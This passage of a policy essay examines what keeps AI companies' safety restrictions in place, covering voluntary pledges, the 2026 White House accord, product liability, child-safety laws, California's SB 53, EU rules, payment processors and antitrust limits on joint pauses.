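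The pause in general releases could cost Anthropic more than the delay in training, because it has no end date and affects products Anthropic could otherwise sell. If the pause lasts until the summer and customers start to leave, but Anthropic still waits until its classifiers pass, that would be strong evidence that a deliberate limit can survive competition. If Anthropic instead ends the pause soon after a rival's launch, with no measurable improvement in the classifiers, the sceptics would be right.

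Outside evaluators could also determine whether the six-week delay was real. Johnson reported that METR and two other organisations now have employee-like access at Anthropic, so they could check whether the company had planned to begin pretraining in November and what it did with the computers instead.

The behaviour of other companies matters at least as much. If Google or xAI delayed a model without an incident prompting it, or OpenAI adopted its own waiting period, that would suggest that restraint can spread beyond the two companies that practised it in 2026. If no rival has done anything similar by the end of 2027, and Anthropic has dropped its 14-day waiting period or never lengthened it, Amodei's "race to the top" will have failed where he most wanted it to work.

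## What keeps a restriction in place besides a company's own promise?

Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November 2026 and can end that delay at any time. A promise made to a government, alongside rivals, might be harder to drop. AI companies have made such promises since July 2023, when the Biden administration persuaded seven of them to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more had signed by July 2024.

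In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

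The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored highest, at 92%, on helping people identify AI-generated sound and images. But half of them made no such models and mostly got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

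All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues think the market clearly encourages. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Companies seem to keep a promise more reliably when it also helps them sell the product.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. For example, it may protect its model weights well but, for good security reasons, not disclose how. A company with a high score might have done the same things without signing the pledge.

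### Pollution and accidents in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and openness. For years the program had no explicit penalties for members that didn't follow the codes.

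*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in a chemical industry self-regulation programme with those of other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. A company could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements expected of members.

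Later research was more mixed. In a 2013 study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. In another study, they found that the programme had cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI pledges work the same way, they should help most with failures that hurt the developer and least with those that mainly hurt other people.

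### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and release frontier models are supposed to have four layers of control:

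1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The voluntary White House AI safety accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of the accord's practices in place.

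The accord's requirement for an outside auditor is an improvement on the early version of Responsible Care. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so customers and rivals may never learn the findings. Apart from the commitment on hacking, the accord doesn't limit what a model may do, so a company could loosen most of the restrictions on its products without violating the accord.

### Lawsuits after a death

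Lawsuits have changed products faster than pledges have. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. In December, days after a second lawsuit, it introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. OpenAI responded similarly to the Raine family's August 2025 lawsuit, announcing parental controls for ChatGPT a week later and launching them in September.

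Liability can make a company pay for harm after the fact, and the company decides how much caution that risk justifies. It neither sets a ceiling nor requires the company to publish anything in advance. The amount a company might have to pay is hard to estimate. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google to proceed, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict that other companies could use to estimate what such a death might cost them.

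People harmed by software in the European Union should soon find it easier to sue. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

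Liability doesn't deter harm that nobody can trace, and it works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion whose model causes $10 trillion of damage can't compensate the victims for most of their losses, so it has no financial reason to worry about the last $9 trillion.

### Chatbots and children

Laws to protect children can impose limits directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the child to engage in sexual conduct. It must also remind the child every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

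The clearest case of a regulator changing a chatbot to protect children came earlier, under a law not written for chatbots. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. When it restored access four weeks later, it required Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

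The regulator quickly got OpenAI to add an age check, but the check gave children little protection because any child could pass it by ticking a box. Regulators had a stronger effect on xAI, which restricted Grok's photo editing within days of two countries blocking the product.

Customers can also resist a limit that a regulator prompts. In February 2023 the same Italian authority acted against Replika, a companion app, over risks to minors. Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone that month, though it described the change as a general safety measure. After paying users protested, it restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February. It kept the restriction for newcomers, who had less reason to complain because they had never had the feature.

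### Publishing the plan

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most compute-intensive models must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not specify how strict a company's framework must be. The company can weaken it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly this when it dropped its promise to pause, so the law would not have prevented that change.

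The law makes it riskier for a company to ignore a commitment that is still in its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required for that model and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Making frameworks enforceable therefore also gives companies a reason to write fewer or vaguer commitments.

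The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to setting a ceiling. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level, though each company chooses its own level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

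SB 53 and the code have changed what companies publish. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. It is much harder to find a documented case in which either one made a company withhold a model or restrict what it would do.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Payment companies can pressure a site to restrict content without a new law. Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, including many for sexual content. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content, saying it had to do so to keep its payment partners. Its card processor dropped it in May anyway because the site still allowed AI-generated sexual material. That month Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, citing payment companies and new laws.

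This pressure limited what Civitai could host, even when the content was legal. For a small site, losing card payments can be worse than any fine. But after Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 by July.

Payment companies also have much less power over the largest developers. A processor loses little business by dropping a small website but would lose a lot by dropping OpenAI. It also has little reason to care whether a developer restricts biology questions or autonomous agents, because those uses don't threaten the processor's reputation.

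### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies that fear their rivals will loosen their limits could all agree to keep their own, but competition law makes this risky. Two competitors that agree to withhold something customers want, and earn more as a result, as the firms in the two-firm example would, look very much like a cartel.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines several forms of cooperation between AI companies, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Possible legal objections include restricting output and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint pause is the most exposed to the first objection because its purpose is to produce less for a while. Sharing a method for catching jailbreaks carries far less legal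 risk.

A court may strike down an agreement between competitors even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said price competition led to unsafe work, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would have a better case if they showed that a pause improved their products, but they might still lose.

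Even a public promise to hold back if rivals do the same might raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against a publisher of coupon inserts whose chief executive had used an investor call to propose ending a price war. A safety commitment is quite different from an offer on prices, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against making it too specific. Vaguer wording would weaken promises to match rivals, which are the kind that work best in theory.

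Felstead points out that the fear of a lawsuit can discourage a company from cooperating even if it would win. US regulators could reduce that fear with guidance on what they allow, and Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. Congress could also create a legal exemption, modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, opposes an antitrust exemption. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Each company can lawfully decide that on its own, but a joint decision would need some of the legal protection Sacks opposes.

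Sacks has good reason to be wary, because an exemption for "safety" could cover an agreement to delay cheaper models or keep out a new competitor. A narrow exemption would be safer. For instance, it could allow a joint pause only for a fixed time, and only after an independent evaluator had confirmed a specific danger.

### Five principles for a law

A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, since companies don't need an agreement to obey the same rule. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, gives more detail on how the principles would work.

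| Principle | What it would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess frontier models when training or internal use begins, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | The government, or testers it licenses, checks for dangerous abilities and can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one |
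| Pacing | An agency stops models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

The first principle mainly produces information, and the last two set upper limits. Parekh thinks the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, would come close to a licensing requirement for training. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

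Amodei's best argument for a law is that voluntary restraint doesn't bind the least careful company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A large enough fine would make both firms in the two-firm example keep their limits, and both would end up richer than without the rule. A law could also cover a close race with a careless rival, where Anthropic's own policy does not require a delay. But a US law would have little power over a developer in China.

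Evaluators would do much less to keep a restriction in place without penalties to back them up. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticised Amodei's September essay for comparing METR's work at Anthropic with bank supervision. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them severely, whereas METR has no such power. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, because it would let the government block a model.

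### Who can afford the rules?

Sacks called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. His best argument is about fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that big labs can absorb these costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

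Suppose rules requiring audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in that much in less than three hours. A start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of it. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic and might profit if its rivals faced higher costs, has warned that such rules could create an oligopoly.

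Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. But then the rules would not cover some of the models that worry safety researchers. VandeHei and Allen note that people can download and customise smaller models until few safeguards remain. An exemption makes sense for a small company that trains nothing dangerous, but not for one that removes the refusals from a model like GLM-5.3.

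The capture objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits cost small companies proportionally more, which helps the leaders. A capability threshold works against the leading company, which reaches it first and may have to wait while its rivals catch up. Anthropic would have little reason to ask for that rule if it wanted only to protect its position, though it might still gain if rivals found the required safeguards harder to build.

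Sacks prefers to rely on product liability and market pressure. He and Amodei disagree less about liability than it seems, since Amodei wants people to be able to sue companies even when those companies follow safety rules. They disagree about whether the government should act before anyone gets hurt. Waiting for lawsuits may be good enough for chatbots that give bad advice, but it isn't for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because no court could make the company pay for the damage.

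Congress may not pass anything soon. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and Senate Democrats are preparing a bill, but Parekh notes that it would need Trump's signature. The White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework could remove rules like SB 53 before Congress agrees on anything stronger. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

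### Eight minutes of revenue

A penalty keeps a limit in place only if the company expects the penalty to cost more than the limit. The largest penalties differ greatly relative to Anthropic's revenue of about $183 million a day.

| Source of pressure | Largest fixed penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | None | None |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
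| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 11 days |
| Product liability | No fixed limit | Depends on the harm |

SB 53's fine is worth eight minutes of a large company's revenue, so it won't stop the company from lifting a valuable restriction. The law matters more for the evidence it produces, which customers, journalists and people suing the company can use. The EU's fines could change a decision, but only if companies expect the European Commission to impose them. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether companies expect it to use that power.

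I think lawsuits and child-safety laws do the most to keep everyday limits in place, because they penalize companies for harm to identifiable victims. Payment companies have a comparable effect on small sites that sell sexual content. None of these does much to protect a capability ceiling in the United States. If Anthropic resumed training early or OpenAI released a model sooner than planned, neither would necessarily break a law, and nobody could sue until the model had caused harm.

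The most important missing evidence is how much companies pay to settle lawsuits and how much insurers charge AI companies. If Character.AI paid a few million dollars, other companies might treat such cases as a normal business expense. Insurance premiums would be even more useful than settlement amounts because they reflect an estimate of future costs. If an insurer charged more for a product without a particular safeguard, the extra premium would be part of the cost of removing that safeguard.

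Researchers could measure the effect of child-safety laws more directly by opening test accounts for 15-year-olds in states with and without such a law, sending the same requests from each, and repeating the test after another state's law took effect. If protections improved only where the law applied, the law was probably responsible. If they improved everywhere at once, the company might have applied one state's rule nationwide or been planning the change anyway, and researchers would need internal records to tell which.
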